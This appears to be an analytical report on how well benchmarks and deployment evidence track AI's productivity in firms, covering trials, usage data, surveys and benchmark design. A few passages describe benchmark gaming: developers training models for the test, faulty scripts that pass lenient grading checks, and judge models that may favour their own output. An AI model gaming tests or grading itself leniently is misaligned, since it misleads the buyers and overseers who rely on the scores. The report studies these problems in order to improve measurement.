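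The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

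When developers withhold tasks from a trial, the results can hide progress in AI as well as understate its benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and saves no time on the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer withholds 20 of those 40, the measured saving is 12.5%. Next year's model cuts the time for the same 40 tasks by three quarters, so the true saving rises to 30%. But if the developer now withholds 30 of them, the measured saving falls to 10.7%, and AI appears to have become less useful.

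Comparing two models avoids most of this, because nobody has to give up AI. METR compared two Claude models in a pilot on a single programming task and measured a speed-up of 1.8 times, far more than Merali's 8% a year.

### Agents inside firms

Trials with developers in their normal jobs have produced mixed evidence on whether AI helps. Those reviewed in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found results ranging from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant rise. The paper itself estimates that Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests, but the agents were rolled out without random assignment. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which the average gain was 26% but senior developers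 who knew their code gained little or nothing.

The most detailed recent evidence on agents comes from customer service. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report on a trial of an AI agent at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, with 647 workers and 680,676 customer chats. The data are from August 2024, so the agent is old. Randomly chosen workers supervised the agent while it handled standard requests. They took over when it got into difficulty and handled all other chats themselves. The remaining workers had no agent.

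Standard requests, about 6% of all chats, took 17% less time with the agent. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. On the other chats, workers with an agent were 1.8% faster and customers rated them slightly higher, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. By a rough weighting, these other chats account for more of the time saved than the agent's chats because there were so many of them, but a benchmark of the agent's chats would not measure this benefit.

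It would also have missed some of the cost. The agent finished 35% of its chats without any human help. These took 65% less time than similar chats handled by people, and customers were about equally likely to return with the same problem, so a test such as τ²-Bench, which checks whether the database is right at the end, would probably count most of them as successes. Yet customers rated them 0.86 points lower. When the agent had already made a customer angry before a worker took over, the chat took 41% longer than a similar one without the agent, and the rating was 0.93 points lower. (These comparisons rely on matching similar chats, so they are less certain than the main results.)

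Other experiments find that agents can raise output without improving everything an employer cares about. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired participants with either a person or an AI agent to make advertisements. Those with an agent made 50% more advertisements per worker. Their advertisements had better text but no better images, and were more alike. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study, found that coding agents raised productivity but harmed understanding, which may matter later when someone has to fix the code.

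None of these trials compares several models inside a firm, but a Harvard trial registered in the AEA RCT Registry as *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* does vary the agent. It takes place in a large company and compares agents built with local knowledge, one built centrally and Microsoft's standard Copilot.

### Testing people and AI together

If people and models work together, a test could include both. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in the position paper *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call this a centaur evaluation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, lists what the designer has to fix: who the people are, what they and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. For model $i$, the team's performance is

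$$Y = f_i(K, L)$$

where $K$ is the computing budget and $L$ the minutes of human time. The evaluation reports the person alone, $f_i(0,L)$, the model alone, $f_i(K,0)$, and the two together. In Merali's trial, the figures for the very best models were about 3.5, 6 and 4.3. The model added 0.8 points to the person's work, and the person took 1.7 points off the model's. An ordinary benchmark gives only the 6.

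Merali's result is not unusual. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In one example, the AI was right 73% of the time, the person 55% and the team 69%. The person did much better with the AI but often overruled it when it was right.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson also argue on social grounds that tests in which models imitate people encourage developers to replace workers, and that tests of human-AI teams would encourage them to build better tools. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. An employer can accept the case for measuring teams without sharing this social aim. Team tests may also fail to serve it, because a manager who learns that the AI scores 73% alone and 69% with an employee might well remove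 the employee.

Researchers can test how well people work with AI by adapting an existing benchmark or writing new tasks. *ChatBench* (2025) adapted MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, by having participants discuss each question with an AI system and paying them ten cents for each correct answer. *CentaurEval* (2025) uses new programming tasks that neither a person nor an AI agent can do well alone, so it is useful for comparing how well models cooperate with people, but not for estimating how much of a firm's work needs such cooperation.

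The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also suggests that firms compare models in their own workflows. The guidelines for randomised trials warn that such a comparison can go wrong if the provider updates a model halfway through or if people secretly use a different one.

Such a comparison also needs a lot of people if the difference between the models is small. The number of workers needed per model, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ minutes, is roughly

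$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of task times. The standard errors in Merali's second trial imply a $\sigma$ of about 20 minutes, around an average of 27. An 8% difference is 2.1 minutes, so a firm would need about 1,450 workers per model if each did one task. Merali had roughly 25. A speed-up of 1.8 times, as in METR's pilot, would save 12 minutes, and about 45 workers per model would be enough. A firm can manage with fewer if each worker does several tasks with both models in random order, because differences between fast and slow workers then cancel out.

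## What can be learned from the firms that already use AI?

People in firms that already use AI find it worth using for a lot of work, but the firms' records rarely show how much it is worth, or whether a model with higher benchmark scores would be worth more. Few employers can run a trial large enough to tell two models apart, so buyers and forecasters rely on evidence from everyday use, much of which belongs to companies that sell AI.

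| Signal | What it records | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | What people ask a model to do, and how often | The model's developer |
| Comparisons in live products | Outcomes when chance decides which model serves a customer | The company that runs the product |
| Acceptance and resolution rates | Whether a user kept the output or a support ticket closed | The product's seller and the firm using it |
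| Renewals and spending | Whether someone with a budget went on paying | The seller and the firm |
| Statements in model launches | The opinion of a customer the developer chose | The developer |
| Surveys of managers | What managers believe AI has done | Statistical agencies, consultancies and developers |

### Usage records

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had a classifier label what each conversation in its chat and office products produced. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends, so counting all conversations overstates use at work.

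Such records clearly show what people try to do with AI, but not what happens to the work after the conversation ends. In January, Anthropic (2026) added estimates of success, which it got by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. Claude can see a complaint the user makes in the conversation, but would miss a client sending the report back the next day. That is one reason to treat the estimates as generous. Another is that models in Epoch AI's office test preferred their own output to better human work.

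Even so, they made the picture less rosy. According to *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the January report, Claude sped up tasks that need a college-level education twelvefold and succeeded at 66% of them. If such a task takes an hour by hand, a twelvefold speed-up cuts it to five minutes. But if the user has to redo the 34% that fail, the average is

$$5 + 0.34 \times 60 \approx 25 \text{ minutes}$$

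which is a speed-up of 2.4 times, before any time for checking. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company roughly halved its forecast of productivity gains after counting failures, and that success fell as the work got more complex.

Success rates also depend on which tasks people give AI, and people mostly give it tasks they expect to go well. Suppose an office has 40 easy jobs and 40 hard ones a week. Staff give their first model only the easy jobs, and it completes 36 of them, a success rate of 90%. A better model can complete 95% of the easy jobs and 60% of the hard ones, so staff start giving it all 80. It completes 62, but the recorded success rate falls to 77.5%. A forecaster who relied on that rate would wrongly conclude that AI had got worse.

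Selection among users works in the other direction. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that longer-standing users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. PPC Land adds that the advantage of people with at least six months' experience remains after controls for task, model, country and type of use. If people are learning, firms will keep gaining from a model for months after they buy it. But people also give up on tools that don't suit their work. If half of 100 new users have jobs where Claude succeeds 80% of the time and half have jobs where it succeeds 50% of the time, their average success rate is 65%. If 40 of the first group and 20 of the second still use it six months later, then even if nobody has learned anything, the average among those who remain is 70%.

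Heavy use of AI does not imply that it creates much value. Anthropic finds that conversations about better-paid work use more tokens, the units of text that models process, and describes this as cost tracking the value of work. But it measures value by the median wage in the occupation that normally does the task. A shopkeeper's request for a marketing plan would be valued at a marketing manager's wage of $80 an hour, whether or not the plan increased sales. Token use also tracks wages only loosely. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

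According to the June report, people leave more decisions to Claude in Claude Code, its programming product, than in the chat and office products, even when the model is the same. The median chat conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single user prompt. Two firms could therefore buy the same model, with the same benchmark scores, and spend very different amounts of staff time using it.

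Stewart describes a tool that Epoch AI built for exploring ChatGPT usage, using metadata from 8.3 million messages. He also reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. People who use AI that often presumably benefit from it, but metadata can't show how much.

### Comparisons in live products

The most useful deployment evidence for choosing a model comes from A/B tests, which are controlled comparisons in a live product. For example, a company can send each customer who contacts support to one of two models at random and compare the results.

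It also makes small differences visible, at least to large companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of resolved chats from 60% to 61%, the company needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.24}{0.01^2} \approx 38{,}000$$

chats per model, where $p$ is the resolution rate and $\delta$ the difference. The trial at Taobao had easily enough. A firm with 500 chats a month would need almost 13 years, so it has to look for bigger differences or rely on someone else's results. The companies that hold those results have little reason to publish them, because a competitor could use them too.

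A live comparison can still favour the wrong model. If the company wrote its instructions for the old model, the new one starts at a disadvantage that a week's work might remove. The comparison also shows only which model does better on the outcome the company records.

An AI agent's resolution rate, the share of tickets it closes, can fall even when it solves more problems, because a ticket also closes when the customer gives up. Suppose an agent closes 70 tickets in 100, 55 because it solved the problem and 15 because the customer gave up. A new model solves 60 and passes more of the others to staff, so only five customers give up. Its resolution rate is 65%, down from 70%. If the agent's seller charges for each closed ticket, it earns less from the new model than from the old one.

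Acceptance rates have a similar weakness, since they did not track how much programmers got done in the trial by Mozannar and colleagues.

### Renewals and spending

A renewal is a stricter test than use, because someone has to decide that the product is worth its price. But a firm may renew because its staff like the product or because it expects next year's models to be better, and it may cancel because a rival is cheaper. Renewals are therefore better evidence of whether AI is worth its price than of which model does the best work.

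Spending is easier to observe and harder to interpret. A firm's bill is

$$\text{spending} = \text{tasks} \times \text{tokens per task} \times \text{price per token}$$

and only the number of tasks has much to do with useful work. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how prices have moved from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Compared model by model, prices fell by about 10% a year. After an adjustment for quality, which he estimated from benchmark scores, they fell by about 52% a year. Yet the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, used more tokens faster than tokens got cheaper. A firm whose bill has doubled may be getting twice as much done, or it may be doing the same work with models that think for longer.

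Zhu also checked his method by leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly change in his price index moved by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, two-thirds as much as the quality-adjusted decline of 0.73. So the faulty scores, though harmless for ranking models, would have badly misled anyone who used them to measure a trend.

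Companies that sell AI have begun to supply their own measures of its value. According to *What Anthropic's AI spending reports mean for you* (Owen, 2026), Anthropic now gives managers a report on what a team produced with its AI, what that cost and where the work went wrong. The report draws on usage data and employee surveys. This is more information than most firms have had, but Anthropic decides what counts as output.

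### What customers say at a launch

OpenAI quotes four customers in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The trading firm Jane Street praises the model's results on its internal coding benchmarks and says the code needs less rework. Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, calls Astra a significant improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Cognition reports a record result on its own benchmark for software testing. Higgsfield AI, which sells creative tools, says Astra uses up to 20% fewer tokens than other models it has tried.

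None of the four customers gives a sample size, a method or an example of failure, and "up to 20%" describes the best case. Three of them sell products built on such models, so praising the model also promotes their products. Jane Street and Harvey both compare the model with OpenAI's previous one, which doesn't help a buyer choose between developers. A more basic problem is that these customers were describing tests from before the model went on general sale, so their statements are about private benchmarks and contain almost no evidence from deployment.

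The private benchmarks may be excellent, and closer to the customers' work than any public test, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote. Suppose 40 customers try a new model that is on average no better than the old one, and their measured changes vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The four with the largest gains would truthfully report an average gain of about 17 points.

### Surveys and interviews

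About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune published in December 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Benchmark scores rose a great deal over the same period, so the unchanged share looks like strong evidence that progress on benchmarks does not carry over to firms.

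This evidence is weaker than it looks because it counts the firms that gained and doesn't measure how much they gained. If AI raised profits at the same 37% of companies by 1% last year and 3% this year, the effect would have tripled but the share would have stayed the same. The Census figure has the same limitation, since a firm that uses AI for one newsletter counts as much as one that has rebuilt its claims department around it. Managers also have to guess what profits would have been without AI. The developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI on their own tasks by almost 40 percentage points, and estimating its effect on a whole company is harder.

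The chief economist of the asset manager Apollo Global sees no financial payoff from AI outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). He also warns that mainstream companies are cutting back on AI, as Moore (2026) reports in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*. Both he and McKinsey's managers could be right, because small gains at a third of companies could easily fail to show up in figures for the whole economy. Some of the managers may also be mistaken.

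Managers may also not hear about the gains. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, describes an executive whose staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. They had reason to keep quiet, since 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees.

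The interviews also revealed problems that a count of hours saved would leave out. Some heavy users sent colleagues long AI-written instructions, which staff called "Claude grenades". One set, for the IT team, ran to seven pages. Reading such instructions takes a quarter of an hour, though the sender spends only seconds on them. At another company, an investment chief found that an AI-written financial forecast was based on outdated assumptions.

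Interviews like these can show what can happen, but not how often it does. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the companies, all of them its customers, for their range and doesn't present them as representative. Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users has the same bias. About 30% of respondents have computing jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic also left out people with fewer than five sessions, which probably excluded some who tried Claude and found it useless.

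### Inside the companies that make the models

AI developers publish some of the most detailed figures on AI at work, drawn from their own firms. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August 2026. While the use of agents was spreading, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts.

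The six-to-one ratio measures activity rather than value. The sales figure is not much better, because demand for Anthropic's products was growing anyway and would have raised sales per person even without agents. A more careful comparison followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new tools. This rules out the possibility that the best employees simply adopted AI first. It doesn't rule out that people adopt a tool when a busy project begins, and it doesn't show that the code got better as its quantity increased.

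The same study shows a limit to the gains, because even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. A new model that removed every other cause of delay would cut total delay by only a fifth. A model that needed less supervision could cut it by far more, but most benchmarks don't include a person the model has to wait for, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less waiting.

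The second case is OpenAI and Google, which have both published data on how long a task AI can complete in real use inside the company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these figures with benchmark-based time horizons, which he calculates by converting each model's capability index into METR's measure. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the one seen inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

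A gap of this size makes the scores almost worthless as a guide to level, but a forecaster could live with it if it stayed the same. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that it might. In this essay, models pay a "messiness tax" when they move from tests to real work, which multiplies the length of task they can handle by a constant $c$ below 1:

$$H_{\text{work}} = c\,H_{\text{test}}$$

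With $c = 1/33$, performance on real work lags behind performance on the benchmarks by about five doublings ($\log_2 33 \approx 5$). If horizons doubled every four months, for instance, the delay would be about 20 months, after which AI systems would do as well in firms as they had on the benchmarks.

Naam's figures are evidence against a constant tax. From June to October, the time horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted, so $c$ was shrinking. But the figures cover only four months at one company, and converting an index into a time horizon gets less reliable as models pass the range that METR has measured. Real use also reflects what people choose to delegate. An engineer who prefers to check the work every hour will hand over one-hour tasks, even to a model that could work all day.

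### Are the tests wrong, or are firms slow?

Benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effects in firms, and the two main explanations lead to different forecasts. One is that benchmarks measure the wrong things, in which case models are less useful than they appear and larger effects will require better models. The other is that organisations are slow to change, in which case models already have much of the necessary ability and the effects would keep growing for years even if models stopped improving.

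Sun and colleagues, who built Agents' Last Exam, call the gap "largely an evaluation problem". Codex with GPT-5.5 got full marks on only 24% of their tasks but scores 82% on Terminal-Bench. They also found that 16 earlier benchmarks together had no tasks from 13 of their 55 fields. They argue that once a field has a widely used test, as image recognition had with ImageNet, progress speeds up and deployment often follows. That is a reason to build tests for law and manufacturing, but it is hard to tell from such history whether the test caused the progress or researchers wrote it because progress was in reach.

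Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores mislead: designers often build benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people, they often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Their trial at Epoch AI also raises the possibility that models can improve for a long time with little effect on a firm, until they meet its standard for some task and the firm hands that task over, as Epoch did with its basic charts. If so, the effects would arrive late and one task at a time, even if the benchmarks were sound and the firm was quick to adopt AI.

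In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to change society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug then spends years in clinical trials. A higher score on a biology benchmark does not shorten those trials. Messer (2026) makes a similar argument about business in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*. He expects no boom in the productivity data until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it. Anthropic's interviews with companies partly support these arguments, since the companies' most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles.

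The two sides agree more than this suggests. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and this is much the same complaint about tests. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two of the three published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an older example that could support either side. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its developer validated it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals that had been slow to adopt it would have been right to wait, because the developer's test had overstated its accuracy.

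Wan and colleagues have the most direct evidence for slow adoption. They estimated how much time a chatbot could save on each task in the O*NET catalogue and compared this with Anthropic's usage data. Of the 7,159 tasks on which they predicted a time saving of at least 25%, 5,681 (79%) had little or no Claude usage. Online merchants, for example, could use a model to reconcile bank statements with payment records, but few seem to do so.

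The predictions, however, come from a language model that simulated a worker. It broke each task into steps and estimated how long each step takes with and without a chatbot, but nobody timed real workers. The estimates bear some relation to actual use, since 73% of the tasks that people use Claude for had a predicted time saving of at least 25%. But this match may only reflect what the model learned from its training data about how people use chatbots.

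The measure of use also exaggerates the gap. AI counts as little used for a task if the task gets less than 0.0025% of the work-related traffic on Claude's website. The average occupation in O*NET has about 18 tasks, so an occupation needs roughly 0.05% of that traffic for its typical task to reach the threshold. An occupation with about 70,000 people makes up that share of the US workforce of about 155 million. Members of a smaller occupation could use Claude as much as everyone else and still appear to make little use of it for most of their tasks. The count also leaves out anyone who does the task with ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot.

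AI developers' own offices are a useful comparison because reluctance to adopt AI can hardly explain a gap there between benchmark scores and useful work. If Naam's figures are right, benchmarks overstate what models do in real use by a factor of 30 or more even among the people who build them, which supports Sun and colleagues. Anthropic's experience supports Kapoor and colleagues, since the company adopted agents as fast as it could and then found that its employees' attention limited what it could get done with them.

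Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time. If a firm keeps its organisation as it is and gives randomly chosen teams a higher-scoring model, a quick rise in output would mean that the model had been the constraint. If it keeps the model and reorganises randomly chosen teams, a rise would suggest that the organisation had been. The timing of adoption would also be evidence. Epoch AI guesses in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that adoption will rise once models can operate a computer quickly and reliably. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for a computer task that took its predecessor 75, and it succeeds slightly more often. If use at ordinary firms jumps within months of such an improvement, they had been waiting for better models, but if it keeps rising slowly at the old rate, something else is limiting it.

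Researchers could also test the simulated savings directly. They could draw 140 tasks at random from the 5,681 that see little use, recruit two people in the right occupation for each task, and let one of them, chosen by coin toss, use a model. If completion times vary as much as they did in Merali's office trial, 280 people would be enough to detect an average time saving of 25%. The result would show whether firms have been missing a real saving by not using Claude for those tasks.

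## Why is it hard to build a test that tracks productive work?

Most changes that make a test more like real work also make it more expensive, harder to repeat or harder to grade. Developers may also start training for a test once its scores matter. More money would solve some of these problems, but it wouldn't let test designers determine which work is most valuable or know now what a piece of work will be worth next year.

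### Which tasks count

GDPval chose occupations by their total wages, so it tests work that employers spend a lot on. But a large wage bill doesn't show where AI help would be most welcome or most worth paying for.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) based *JobBench* on the work that people want to hand over to AI. They used a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated the duties of their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they would like AI to take them over. From the occupations that averaged above 3, the researchers picked 35 with large total wages and wrote 130 tasks. Reporters, for example, want help with checking facts, so in one task the model must compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance and identify the communities at risk. A GDPval task for reporters, by contrast, supplies the sources and requires an edited article. One drawback of relying on preferences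 is that the duties workers most want to hand over may matter little to their employer.

Kan and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, object that many tasks can't justify the price of the strongest models. They built GDPx around eleven fields where they expect those models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. The top model scored only 12% when GDPx came out in November 2026, so there is plenty of room for improvement. But an office that does mostly routine work learns little from it, and the choice of fields depends on the designers' forecast of where AI will be profitable.

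The choice of tasks can change which model leads. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses GDPval's public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 came first, Fable 5.2 came sixth, and no OpenAI model was in the top 15. That leaderboard uses Elo ratings, in which a model $d$ points ahead of another should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their comparisons. Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 by 36 points, so it should win about 55% of their comparisons, and this lead could be due to chance. Any OpenAI model on the list is at least 100 points behind Fable 5.2, so it should lose at least 64% of their comparisons.

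Differences in grading may explain part of this reversal. GDPval-AA compares two models' documents side by side, while GDPx grades each task separately and gives no partial credit in law and finance. But OpenAI still led GDPx when Kan and colleagues gave partial credit in those two fields and dropped three others where safety filters sometimes block the models.

A cleaner comparison keeps the tasks and grading the same and changes only how much each task counts. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 office tasks and recorded how long each one took people and roughly what it would cost to outsource. GLM-5.2 led Qwen3.7-Plus by 17.9 to 17.5 when all tasks counted equally, but Qwen3.7-Plus led by 14% when tasks were weighted by price and by 15% when they were weighted by time. GLM-5.2's lead was so small that the weights probably separated two nearly equal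 models rather than reversing a real difference. The prices are also rough, because only about a fifth of the tasks had a known price and experts estimated the rest.

Weighting by value also makes a score noisier, because a few expensive tasks dominate it. If $CV$ is the standard deviation of the values divided by their mean, $n$ weighted tasks give about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + CV^2}$$

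tasks of equal weight. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average value of GDPval's 220 public tasks at $398, with a standard deviation of $599, so a value-weighted score would be as noisy as an ordinary score from about 67 tasks. In the full set, one task out of 1,320 accounts for about 6% of the total value. These values depend on estimates of how long each task takes, which also differ. The median for the 220 public tasks is five hours according to OpenAI and 2.34 hours according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026).

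Designers also often filter tasks by how well models do on them. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about spreadsheets, professionals started from work in which leading models had failed them, so it leaves out much of what models already do well. Li and colleagues kept a task in JobBench only if their test runs, taken together, had met more than 90% of its rubric, because they wanted proof that the task was possible. That rule excludes most of what no model can do yet. As with APEX-Agents, this filtering makes the scores a poor guide to how well models do such work in general.

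### How much of a company to build

The easiest test to repeat gives the model a request and the files it needs. *WorkWorlds* measures how much supplying those files matters. Its designers rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from donated records before anyone wrote a task. Each test run fixes a date and an employee's position, which together determine the files the model can see. Two experts then wrote eight tasks based on real events at the company, and each expert picked the files they would attach to each task.

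Three models did every task both with files selected by an expert and with every file the employee could see. An expert usually selected about nine files, while some employees could see 775. The models met 76.7% of the rubric points with the selected files and 68.0% with all the files. They did worse with all the files because they found the evidence they needed 73% of the time, against 90% with the selected files. When they had read that evidence, they met about the same share of the points with all the files (84%) as with the selected ones (83%).

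Searching also affected the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files but by only 7.7 with the selected ones, so a buyer who saw only the result with selected files would have underestimated Opus's advantage. Scores for the same task differed by 6.6 points on average depending on which expert selected the files, a third of the gap between the best and worst models. These results come from eight tasks at one company, and the 95% interval for the overall difference runs from 1 to 16 points.

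Even in this company, nobody else edits a file or sends a message while the model works. Simulated colleagues, like those in ORGWorld, can test whether a model asks the right person, but they have only the information the designers gave them. If a language model plays the colleagues, their answers may also vary between runs.

Tasks that depend on the web are even harder to repeat. A search that works this year may fail next year because a page has disappeared, or become trivial because someone has published the answer. A designer can save copies of the pages, but then the model no longer has to deal with a changing web, as an employee does. Leaving out web searches may also make a test easier. Models scored 26 to 31 points higher on JobBench's 65 easy tasks, which don't require web searches, than on the 65 tasks in its main set, which may require them. The easy tasks also had fewer conflicting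 sources, so the web may explain only part of the difference.

### Who grades the work

Expert graders can judge almost any kind of work, but they are slow and expensive. For GDPval, OpenAI had each model attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At more than an hour each, they would take one person about a year of full-time work and cost at least $94,000 at the wages OpenAI assumes.

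Appearance can sway expert graders as well as AI graders. When GDPval came out, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate and was especially strong on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The experts' preferences may suit a firm that sends documents to clients better than one that needs figures for internal use.

Model judges are far cheaper, and on average they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts in 66% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other in 71%. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers legal and financial questions, the two best judges had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.60 with experts, and two experts had 0.59 with each other. WorkWorlds ties its rubric points to evidence in particular files, and its judge agreed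 with experts 93.8% of the time, a kappa of 0.85.

Averages like these can hide failures on the work that matters. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the automated judge's marks were on average within 0.01 points of the human reviewers'. The judge passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human reviewer on answers written by people, but failed it on answers written by models, which are the ones a benchmark needs it to grade. There were few reviewers, so this is only a warning sign.

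*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a similar problem with an older judge, GPT-4o, on a Polish legal examination. GPT-4o gave the best answer 90 points and a much worse one 85. It roughly agreed with the examiners about style and language but overlooked many of the legal weaknesses they found. With a judge like this, a developer could raise a model's score by making its answers more fluent, even if they got the law wrong.

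A judge may also favour its own output. GPT-5.6 Sol was both the judge in WorkWorlds and one of the models tested. Experts agreed with 96.3% of its verdicts on its own work and 91.3% of those on Claude Opus 5's, and WorkWorlds reports no self-preference. But the agreement rates don't show whether the wrong verdicts were too harsh or too lenient. If those on Opus's work were mostly too harsh, the judge would still have favoured itself.

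Li and colleagues also checked their judge against a model that costs about twenty times as much, and the two gave scores within 0.7 points of each other. The cheaper judge can therefore replace the expensive one, but both could overrate the same kind of weak answer.

### What automatic checks miss

Zhou and colleagues graded their tasks with programs instead. They argue that judges keep improving, and that replacing the judge would make old and new scores impossible to compare. This is a serious problem for anyone following a trend, and a fixed program avoids it. But to use one, they had to remove requirements that depend on taste, such as making a presentation persuasive.

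Their scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Office workers did each task at least twice, and the best attempt averaged 27.8 out of 100. On 29% of the tasks, even the best attempt scored zero. Either much of the workers' output was unusable or the checks are stricter than an office would be.

Grading programs can also be too lenient. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark. In one, the model must write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts that passed all six tests. One uploaded invented users, another uploaded only the first user, and the third scrambled every email address. From the test code, they concluded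 that wrong data could pass in 13 of the 25 tasks, and they confirmed this for two by running faulty scripts.

One extra line comparing the uploaded file with the original would have caught all three scripts. Most of the gaps were in tasks that produce many records, while the fully checked tasks mostly produce a single record or number. Better checks would close gaps like these with little extra work, but they can't catch every mistake because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a designer can list what a task requires but not all the ways a model might spoil the result. Artificial Analysis addresses one of these ways in its version of a legal benchmark by giving no credit to work that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every rubric point.

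### Public or secret tasks

Hua and colleagues could find these faults only because Mercor had published the tests. The official copy was inaccessible when they audited the tests in October 2026, so they had to use a copy on another site. OmegaUse-OfficeVal is entirely public, including the grading programs, so anyone can audit it in the same way.

Developers can also train their models on public tasks, or on thousands of imitations. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up. To see why, suppose a model's score is the sum of its ability at work, $V$, and an advantage that helps only on the test, $G$. If the two are unrelated, the correlation between score and ability is

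$$r = \frac{\sigma_V}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_G^2}}$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_G$ are their standard deviations across models. If $G$ varies a tenth as much as $V$, measured by variance, the correlation is 0.95. If some developers then train heavily for the test until $G$ varies as much as $V$, it falls to 0.71, although no model has become worse at work. Training for a work benchmark can also raise $V$, since a model that practises making spreadsheets for GDPval may make better ones for customers.

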